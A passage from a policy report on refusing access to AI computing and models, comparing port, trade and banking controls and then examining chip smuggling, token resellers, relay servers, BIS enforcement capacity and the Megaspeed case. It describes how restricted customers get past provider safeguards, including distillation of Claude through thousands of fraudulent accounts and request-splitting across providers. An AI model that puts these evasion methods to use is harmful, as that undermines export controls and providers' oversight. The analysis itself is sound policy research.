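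These cases suggest that cards work best on countries that want to sell fish to the EU. The cases are better evidence that countries changed their laws and monitoring than that illegal fishing fell, since illegal fishing is hard to count. A red card also hurts fishers who obey the rules, because it applies to the country's whole fleet.

The United States has threatened something similar in connection with the remote-access rule. Legal 500 reports that BIS will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may consider:

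- restrictions on imports from them;
- new licence requirements;
- a lower status under US export controls;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved in evasion.

Governments in Malaysia or Singapore have reason to take this seriously, because their data centres need American chips. But the EU's process is easier to respond to, because a yellow card gives a country a warning, a list of problems and a chance to fix them before any trade ban. BIS has already imposed licence requirements on five countries and, according to The National Law Review, can add others under the rule. Its criteria for granting those licences give governments some idea of what it wants, but they are less specific than a list of reforms.

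US import restrictions could also affect exporters that have nothing to do with computing, whereas the EU responds to illegal fishing by refusing fish.

### From ports to data centres

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney likens the cloud to a border crossing in the title of its analysis of the remote-access rule. The more detailed comparison below is an inference from the rules for ships and computing, not a finding from a published study:

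| Ships | Rented computing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Data centre | A ship has to arrive in person, while a customer can connect from anywhere |
| Flag state | Country of the customer's headquarters | An owner can change a ship's flag more easily than a company can change its ultimate parent |
| Ship identification number | Company registration and ownership records | A ship normally keeps its number for life, while a new subsidiary gets a new registration |
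| Inspection | Identity checks and measurements of computing use | An inspector can open the engine room, but a provider does not normally see a customer's code |
| Shared database of inspections and bans | Public sanctions and export control lists | Cloud providers have no common record of the customers they have refused |

Larger merchant ships have a permanent seven-digit identification number from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The number stays with the hull even if an owner repaints the ship, renames it or registers it in another country. Owners can falsify the number, but inspectors can still measure and photograph the ship. By contrast, a restricted company can set up a new subsidiary in days, and there may be nothing to inspect except documents.

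A ship can also be in only one port at a time, while a company can split its computing among unconnected data centres and stay below the remote-access rule's limit at each. A shared database could reveal the split, but providers would have to give one another information about their customers, which would raise the privacy problems described earlier. If they also agreed to refuse the same companies, they could break competition law.

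The two systems also refuse access for different reasons. Ports ban a ship because of its condition and record, and the owner can usually end the ban by repairing the ship. A developer headquartered in Shanghai cannot pass the remote-access rule's headquarters test by behaving better, so it has more reason to hide its identity than to change its behavior.

Port rules are more useful as a model for banning customers for their conduct, such as lying about their identity or breaking limits on use. One lesson is to act on repeated failures. The classifier described earlier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. If a provider used it to check an innocent customer six times and the errors were independent, the chance of at least three false alarms would be about 0.05 per cent. But the same unusual program might cause a false alarm every time, so the provider would still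 need to ask the customer for an explanation.

The comparison works better if the data centre is the ship and the chip supplier is the port. A data centre is large, stays in one place and has to return to its suppliers for newer chips. Through the supplier, BIS can inspect the data centre's customer records and threaten to stop future deliveries if the data centre breaks the rules. Unlike the developer in Shanghai, the data centre can regain access by changing whom it serves. The chips it already has will keep working, much as a banned ship can keep sailing between other ports, so the threat is strongest when the operator is about to expand.

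## What do trade and banking controls show?

A port can refuse a ship because the ship eventually has to dock. A government that wants to keep machine tools, chemicals or money from certain customers has to rely on exporters and banks in many countries, and any one of those firms might serve the customers anyway.

### Trade controls that leave the decision to each country

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. As of 2025 it had 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China.

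Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of goods and technology to control. Each member then puts the lists into its own law and decides whether to license a sale. If Japan refuses to let a company sell a sensitive machine tool to a particular buyer, Germany can still approve the same sale. Germany has agreed to tell the other members within 60 days, but they can't block the sale. COCOM, the Western group that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994, was stricter, because members generally needed one another's consent to make an exception.

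The consensus rule makes the lists slow to change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian objections have blocked many updates, and several other members have adopted matching controls on their own. In September 2024 the United States adopted such controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave its allies a commercial reason to do the same.

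Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Wassenaar Arrangement as evidence that countries can govern dangerous technologies together. But Wassenaar is a weak precedent for their proposal, a global system for halting large training runs, because it has no inspectors and no power to block a sale. Its main benefit is that officials learn which sales other countries have refused and why.

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

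The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and taken business from countries that had given them up. To prevent this, the treaty and its early amendments required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs.

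A simple example shows why this encouraged countries to join. Suppose a country would gain 10 million dollars a year by staying out, and would lose 30 million if every other country refused to trade with it in these goods. If the loss is proportional to the share of the market that has joined, *s*, staying out stops paying when:

30 × *s* > 10, or *s* > 1/3

Each new member makes it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. This process can reverse if a large market leaves.

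The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for their factories to switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to create the fund. A non-member could keep trading if the members decided it was following the rules.

Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals compared with 1990. The trade limits don't fully explain this, because a few companies made most CFCs and they developed substitutes. Smuggling was common in the 1990s, and scientists later traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 to eastern China, although China was a member.

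Members also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A factory might, for example, clean a circuit board with a CFC solvent and leave no trace that a customs officer could detect.

### Certifying countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a similar use of trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries that adopted and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to those countries.

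The organisation would certify governments, not companies. National regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, so a country with leading AI companies would not have to reveal those companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

In the version that Trager and colleagues describe in most detail, each country would license:

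- models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^24 operations;
- companies that train models above a set amount;
- data centres above a set size, such as 1,000 advanced chips.

Under the proposal, a licensed data centre would have to refuse unlicensed developers and projects, and report customers who were training frontier models. Certified countries would also refuse to trade with uncertified ones. The customer in the earlier example, with 750 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

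AI companies and the harm they might cause can both cross borders, so a country with strict rules gets limited protection if developers can move to a country with lax ones. Competition may also push governments to weaken their rules. The proposal assumes that governments can agree on minimum standards, that outsiders can tell whether a country enforces them, and that the threat of losing trade will persuade governments to comply.

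Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments often avoid punishing a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer someone else to bear the cost. With the restrictions already in law, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

Aviation offers some evidence that the threat of exclusion works. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues note that there were 23 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 2019, compared with 41 in 1944, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But aircraft and navigation also improved over those 75 years, so the comparison shows little about how much the threat contributed.

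The import ban would be hard to enforce. A car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks the same as any other car, and a proposed ban on products made with CFCs failed for the same reason. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, but they do not solve the problem of open-weight models, which a company can download from an uncertified country without a customs check.

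The plan also needs the most powerful countries to cooperate. Trager and colleagues point out that nuclear powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, whereas the leading AI countries are competitors. Some countries might use the organisation to learn about rivals' technology. If a key country left, others might follow, and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse. A small group of allies could start sooner and share information more easily, but countries outside it would have less reason to consider its standards legitimate.

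Uncertified countries might also complain to the World Trade Organization, which would consider how important the restriction's goal was, how much the restriction contributed to that goal, how much it limited trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls could pass this test if they were effective and followed international standards. The country imposing the restriction could also invoke the exceptions for national security, but this defence would be weaker for a ban on every product that involved uncertified AI than for a ban on exporting advanced chips.

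### How much crime do bank checks stop?

Banks have checked customers for decades, but there is little evidence that this prevents much crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about 1.6 trillion dollars in 2009, and that authorities seized well under 1 per cent of it. These figures don't measure how many criminals gave up because a bank refused them, which is the effect that matters most for refusing access to cloud computing and AI models.

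Banks also report suspicious activity to governments. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 per cent of its reports. The institute wanted lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the figure probably understates the reports' value. It still suggests that banks file many reports mainly to protect themselves.

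Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested identity checks more directly. They posed as consultants and contacted firms that set up companies for clients, sending more than 7,000 emails across over 180 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent that asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

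The experiment was about forming companies rather than opening bank accounts, but cloud providers depend on the same company records. A shell company can give a cloud provider genuine registration documents even when there is no reliable record of who owns it.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, assesses whether countries have the right laws and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. The threat of being listed may therefore do more to change laws than to reduce money laundering.

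Small banks pay proportionally more for these checks. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that compliance cost each of the three smallest about 2 per cent of its operating expenses in 2018, and each of the three largest less than 1 per cent. Small data centre operators are likely to have the same disadvantage.

### Why banks drop lawful customers

Some of the worst harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Regulators call it "de-risking" when a bank drops a whole group of customers instead of judging each one. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil handled a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. Oxfam estimated that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction on competition grounds, which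 gave it time to find other banks.

In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of US charities working abroad reported similar difficulties with banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, which affected about 6 per cent. A customer can lose much of the benefit of a service even when the provider does not refuse it outright.

Banks also refuse to serve other banks. According to the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, the number of active correspondent banks (those that make payments for banks in other countries) fell by about a fifth from 2011 to 2018. Banks ended these relationships partly because they feared penalties and partly because some earned too little to be worth keeping.

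US sanctions encourage this caution because they impose strict liability, which means that the Treasury can fine a company for a breach the company did not know about. The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose each customer in a group earns a bank 5,000 dollars a year, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a breach that costs the bank 1 million dollars:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The expected penalty is twice the profit, so the bank drops the whole group, including the 99 in every 100 who would have caused no breach. A thorough check that cost 3,000 dollars and halved the risk would not change the decision, because the check and the remaining expected penalty would total 8,000 dollars, more than the 5,000 dollar profit.

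If the law protected a bank that had done the thorough check, serving each customer would cost only 3,000 dollars, and the bank could keep the group. About one customer in 200 would still cause a breach. Strict liability avoids these breaches by making the bank bear the risk, but the bank does not count what lawful customers lose when it refuses them.

Actual fines are often much smaller than the maximum, especially when a company reports its own mistake. In 2020 Amazon paid about $135,000, when the maximum was more than $1 billion, over apparent breaches that included orders its software missed because the customer had spelled Crimea "Krimea". Companies still have to consider the worst cases. BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for deliberately hiding transactions with sanctioned countries.

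Resellers make strict liability harder to manage. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to the Treasury and BIS, partly because resellers had supplied its software and services to sanctioned customers. Microsoft had not always obtained the names of the final customers. A cloud provider could demand these names, but might find it cheaper to stop using resellers in certain countries.

### What happened when banks refused spammers

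Payment companies have had more visible success against online sellers of counterfeit goods and unlicensed medicines. To take a card payment, a seller needs an account with a bank that belongs to a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network can fine a bank that serves prohibited sellers, or bar it from offering such accounts.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which service, if refused, would most damage businesses that advertised through spam email. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, herbal products, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They identified the bank that received the money for 76 of the purchases. Only 13 banks were involved, and three of them served the sellers behind more than 95 per cent of the spam.

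That figure measures the amount of spam, not the value of sales. Levchenko and colleagues also assumed that each sales programme used one bank for all its websites, which was true of nearly all the purchases they made.

The sellers' other suppliers were easier to replace than their banks. A web address could cost less than a dollar, and a server from a company that would ignore complaints could cost as little as 30 dollars a month. But Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone who would provide a working payment account in less than five days, and payment companies often held back some of the seller's money as security. Over the next four months many sellers changed banks, but they used only one bank that the researchers had not already seen.

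Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain kinds of online card payment to the few banks that served spammers. The American banks could update their blocklist faster than the spammers could open new accounts. But a lawful online pharmacy that used a blocked bank might also lose its American customers.

Companies whose products the sellers were copying tried a more targeted method. They bought something from a seller to identify its payment account, then complained to the card network, which told the bank to act. Researchers from the same group continued to make purchases until 2012 and recorded what happened after a seller's account disappeared:

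| Next attempt to buy from the same sales programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days, but most of the sellers found another bank. The share of sellers that could no longer accept the researchers' money was only slightly higher than without a complaint. Sellers that changed banks still lost sales during the switch and could forfeit the money their old bank had held back, sometimes more than $1 million.

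Complaints worked better against sellers of pirated software. After a complaint, 38 per cent of the software accounts had no replacement that the researchers could buy through, compared with 13 per cent of the pharmacy accounts. There were only 16 software accounts, so the percentages are rough. A likely reason is that one large software maker had complained about every major seller and then about each new account they opened. Banks had little reason to take a customer who would immediately bring another complaint. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the sales programmes for pirated software had closed.

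The sellers adapted in ways a restricted cloud customer might copy. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products but kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Pharmacies disguised their payments as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. Some began asking buyers for identity documents to keep investigators out, but this also drove away real customers. One person who worked for a pharmacy programme said only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

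Later events showed that controls can fail even when payments pass through only a few banks. Damon McCoy, who took part in this research, found that 97 per cent of the counterfeit luxury trade he traced led to three large Chinese banks, according to WUSF (2016). Sellers who lost their accounts often returned with the same web address and bank. Visa's fines ranged from 5,000 to 200,000 dollars, and McCoy said Visa could not push too hard because the banks gave it access to a huge market. According to a USENIX (2016) summary of one of his talks, counterfeiters had come to depend on specialised payment services designed to withstand complaints.

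Pressure from payment companies can also reduce lawful sales. In July 2025 the games website itch.io hid all its adult games from search results while it reviewed them, because payment companies had objected to some of the content. It said it had to act urgently to keep its payment services. Developers of lawful games lost sales even though no payment company had examined their work.

### What computing can borrow

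The remote-access rule depends on what a supplier knows, so it is less strict than US sanctions. But a seller can't be sure which answers from a data centre operator are good enough, and chip sellers have refused many customers they could lawfully serve. BIS could reduce this problem by specifying which checks would protect a seller that acted honestly. It would have to update the checks regularly, because restricted customers would learn how to pass them.

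Regulators could also adopt test purchases, in which an investigator orders chips through an invented company with a hidden owner to see whether the provider notices. Unlike a count of completed forms, this would measure whether the checks work.

Providers could share lists of customers who had lied about their identity or split orders to avoid a limit. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on how cloud providers can exchange information without breaking competition law. A shared list would also spread mistakes, and a customer that couldn't correct its entry could be excluded from the whole market. HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, and the mosque discovered that World-Check, a database used by many banks, had linked it to terrorism. The database's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in 2017 and paid damages.

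A more limited kind of list could follow the Wassenaar system, in which governments tell one another whom they have refused but each still makes its own decision. Such a list would help Malaysia recognise a customer that Japan had refused, but would not stop Malaysia from approving that customer.

Countries are more likely to cooperate if they gain something from it. Egan and Heim mention a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell the most advanced US chips only to buyers who agree to minimum AI standards. Following the example of the Montreal Protocol, such a scheme could also offer money and technical help to countries that can't easily afford inspections, and let non-members trade if they meet the same standards.

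Egan and Heim warned in 2023 against banning all Chinese customers from American cloud services. They expected a ban to push customers towards Chinese technology or other foreign suppliers, and make American companies lose business. They preferred to let customers rent limited amounts of computing. The remote-access rule partly follows this approach by allowing access below 12 million TPP. But if a seller rejects every data centre with a Chinese customer, the effect is close to the ban that Egan and Heim opposed.

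## How far do gaps between countries and providers weaken refusal?

A customer that one provider refuses can look for another, much as the owner of a banned ship looks for a port of convenience. Its chances depend on four gaps:

- suppliers outside the reach of the state that wants the refusal;
- providers that cannot see one another's customers;
- intermediaries that hide the end user;
- regulators too small to check what providers do.

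### Chinese chips, clouds and models

BIS can put pressure on a Malaysian data centre that wants more American chips. It has much less power over Chinese companies that sell to one another, so how much they weaken refusal depends on how good their products are.

Chips are the weakest substitute. In September 2025, Huawei announced that the first chips in its Ascend 950 series would perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of:

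1,000 × 8 = 8,000

That is about half the figure for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and about a seventh of the B300's. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips of an earlier type. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that this system was faster than Nvidia's best 72-chip rack of the time but used nearly four times as much power.

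Supply is also limited, because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has probably increased its output since then.

Smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China over the previous two calendar years, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Epoch AI also estimated that the smuggled chips had roughly a quarter of the computing power of the chips China bought legally or made itself. They would then provide about a fifth of the combined computing power, although the high estimate of the number smuggled is more than five times the low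 one.

The United States also discourages other countries from using Chinese chips, so it may be able to influence a supplier's foreign customers even when it can't reach the supplier. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei chips anywhere in the world could break US export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Huawei AI servers, but her office soon withdrew the statement.

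Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all rent out computing power from data centres in China, and they could serve a Russian company that every American cloud provider refuses. But they need enough chips to do so. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. They would have had less reason to go abroad if Chinese clouds had enough good chips.

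Models are the easiest product to replace. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all offer hosted models and have published weights. A company that Anthropic refuses loses little if it wants a customer-service chatbot or help with routine programming, but more if it needs the strongest model available. Many Chinese users evidently think the difference is worth paying for, because they buy access to American models from unofficial sellers.

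### The chance of finding one willing provider

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each provider refuses a restricted customer 95 per cent of the time, and its decision doesn't depend on anyone else's. If the customer tries *n* providers, the chance that at least one accepts it is:

1 − 0.95^*n*

This gives 14 per cent for 3 providers and 64 per cent for 20. Although every provider in the example does its job well, a customer that tries all 20 will probably get access from at least one.

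A shared list of refused customers reduces the risk. Suppose the first provider to refuse the customer adds it to the list, and each later provider recognises the customer only 80 per cent of the time because it may use a new name. Each later provider refuses the customer if it recognises them, and otherwise still has a 5 per cent chance of accepting them. The chance of acceptance at each later provider then falls from 5 per cent to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 per cent.

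| Assumption | Chance of at least one acceptance from 3 providers | From 20 providers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Providers decide independently | 14% | 64% |
| Shared list, customer recognised 80% of the time | 7% | 22% |
| Shared list, customer always recognised | 5% | 5% |
| All providers make the same mistakes | 5% | 5% |

Twenty providers might make the same mistakes because they all buy ownership data from one company. A restricted customer is then less likely to find a provider that accepts it by mistake, but if the data wrongly lists the customer as unrestricted, all 20 will accept it.

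Lawful customers are more likely to be refused by every provider when the providers' mistakes are correlated. If three providers each wrongly refuse 3 per cent of lawful customers, independently of one another, fewer than 1 in 30,000 will be refused by all three. If the providers all rely on the same faulty record, they will all refuse the same 3 in every 100.

How useful one acceptance is depends on what the customer needs. In the earlier example, 750 H100s could do about a ninth of GPT-4's training in 90 days. A customer that wanted to finish in that time would need about nine such clusters, but with 20 providers it could expect only one acceptance (20 × 0.05). Nine separate clusters would also train a model less efficiently than a single large cluster, because the links between distant data centres are slow. A customer that only wants to use a finished model, however, may need just one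 account.

A restricted customer can try the same seller repeatedly under different names, so the three-provider column does not describe its position, even though few companies sell the leading hosted models. A seller that stops 99.9 per cent of 100,000 false accounts still admits 100.

### Resellers and relays

An unofficial reseller gathers many accounts with American AI companies and sells access through them, so its customers don't have to open their own. The AI company sees the reseller's accounts but not the people using them. If the company closes an account, the reseller can move its customers to another.

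According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling Chinese customers access to American models such as Claude. Willison (2026) says people buy from such sellers to pay less, to avoid country restrictions or, in some cases, to collect answers for training another model. Because some buyers just want a discount, the size of this market is a poor measure of how many people are evading a refusal.

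The security company Team Cymru has counted the servers, called relays, that pass these customers' requests to AI companies. Researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their total rose to more than 80,000 as they found others afterwards (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The increase therefore doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

Neither figure is a count of users, because one relay can serve many people and another hardly anyone. In one group of 304 relays, the researchers saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong. Closing relays would take a lot of work, because the first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks. The largest host had about 11 per cent of them, so even if it had cooperated fully, only about 1,200 would have closed.

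Team Cymru could not read the requests or the answers. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic about 58 times as much data as they received from it. This could come from large-scale automated questioning, or from ordinary programming work in which a user sends a model long files and gets short corrections back.

Customers of these resellers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services from the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. The researchers, most of them from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, then tested three popular services by buying access to eight models from each.

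Researchers sent a set of questions to each of 24 models and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold a model as GPT-5, but the closest match in both cases was a small open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In a trial with models whose identity the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged correctly labelled models about 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, false positives would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

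A model bought through a reseller can be much less accurate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82 per cent of questions from a medical exam when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the identity test at all three, so a customer can sometimes get the real model. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other 14 services and do not extend these results to them.

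### Copying a model through its answers

A restricted customer that gets access to a hosted model may be able to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which doesn't require the model's weights. The customer can train a weaker model on the hosted model's answers. The customer can also have the hosted model grade the weaker model's answers, then train the weaker model to earn better grades.

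It is normal for a developer to distill its own models, for example to make a cheaper version. Distillation doesn't always take much data. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had improved the reasoning of several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most generated with its R1 model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three sought Claude's most valuable skills, such as reasoning, programming and using software tools. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation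 requests with those of unrelated customers.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. A letter describes more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (quoted in Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic made the claim to US senators and White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

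These totals help explain why distillation is hard for sellers to detect. Over 45 days, the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many requests. The seller has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together, and it may see only part of the pattern if some of the accounts belong to a cloud company's customers.

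After the February accusations, Anthropic said it had strengthened its checks on some types of account and was sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The alleged Alibaba campaign came later and was bigger. Either the new measures did not stop it, or Anthropic had become better at finding such campaigns.

Anthropic says it identified the three developers with high confidence from technical records, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check its figures. None of the four accused companies appears to have published a detailed reply. Markovic reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were running large distillation campaigns. The warning supports Anthropic's general claim but does not confirm its figures.

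Fortune (2026) reports that people also disagree about where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from learning from Claude. Its own use of other people's work has also been controversial, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books.

Osmonbekov (2026) writes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic therefore depends mainly on its contract terms, which are hard to enforce against a company in China that never gave its real name.

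Anthropic argues that distillation makes controls on chips more important, because a developer still needs advanced chips to collect another model's answers at scale and train on them. It also says that some Chinese progress comes from copying American models and is mistaken for proof that chip controls have failed. The second argument is weaker, because Anthropic can count requests to Claude but cannot see its competitors' training, so it cannot measure how much they gained from copying.

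Chinese developers seem to value the newest American models. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

### How much can BIS check?

BIS has a small staff to police American exports as varied as machine tools, firearms and chips. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 585 funded positions in the 2024 financial year, 247 of them in enforcement. About 9 per cent of all positions were vacant. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016.

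By July 2026, BIS enforcement had 299 positions and 25 officials abroad. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. Fewer than 200 current staff are special agents, who carry out criminal investigations, and about a dozen of those agents work overseas, according to The Atlantic, as cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026).

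Congress gave BIS 235 million dollars for the 2026 financial year (Torres, 2026), less than the 303 million the administration had requested (Axios, 2025). Torres also reports a request for 450 million dollars for 2027, which Congress was still considering in late November 2026.

BIS officials made 1,840 visits to check on foreign buyers in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That is about 25 per country, covering all kinds of controlled products. Enforcing the remote-access rule is harder than counting chips, because an official who visits a data centre can confirm that the servers are there but has to examine customer records to learn who is using them from abroad.

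Penalties rose from about 16 million dollars in 2024 to 324 million in 2025. Kessler's main examples are penalties of 252 million dollars against Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, 95 million against Cadence over chip-design software and 36 million against Bosch over electronics and car software. He also cites the indictment of three people accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of AI servers through Southeast Asia.

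None of these cases is about renting out computing power. The closest precedent is probably Microsoft's 2023 settlement over sales through resellers. The remote-access rule is too new to have produced any penalties, so data centre operators have to guess what the penalty for a violation would be. The Applied Materials penalty was less than 1 per cent of that company's 2025 revenue, but a small operator might fear losing access to American chips far more than a fine.

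Delays in licensing could make the rule stricter than BIS intended. In an August 2026 survey of 31 American companies that sell to China, 95 per cent reported delays, and some had waited more than a year, although BIS's policy allows 90 days. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that current and former employees told NPR that Kessler was personally screening every application. If BIS doesn't rule on applications from data centres with existing Chinese customers before the February deadline, the data centres will have to refuse customers whom BIS might have approved.

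### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, involves several of these gaps. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's estimate that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

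The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. In June 2025, BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to the company. US authorities have announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

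For the 17 months between Nvidia's decision and the listing, other sellers had no public notice that they should refuse Megaspeed too. The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to get new American chips and spare parts, but it does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

A staff shortage only partly explains the delay. Former officials told CBS News that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their superiors did nothing. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the administration held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid tension with Beijing. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

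BIS also needs help from the countries where data centres operate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the listing that his country would continue its own investigation of Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). But Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce export controls that another country adopts alone. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud in a case linked to Nvidia chips, alleging that they lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

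Singapore could bring those charges because lying to a supplier was already a crime there. If a Singaporean data centre openly rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it might break the American rule without breaking any law in Singapore. Malaysia has gone further on shipments, requiring permits since July 2025 to export advanced American AI chips, but these permits do not control who uses the chips remotely.

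### Can refusal work if it leaks?

People who think refusal fails can point to smuggled chips, tens of thousands of relays and millions of exchanges through false accounts. Their opponents answer that refused customers still face higher costs, longer delays and more risk. The evasion figures cannot settle the argument because they measure what restricted customers obtained, not what they would have obtained without the restrictions.

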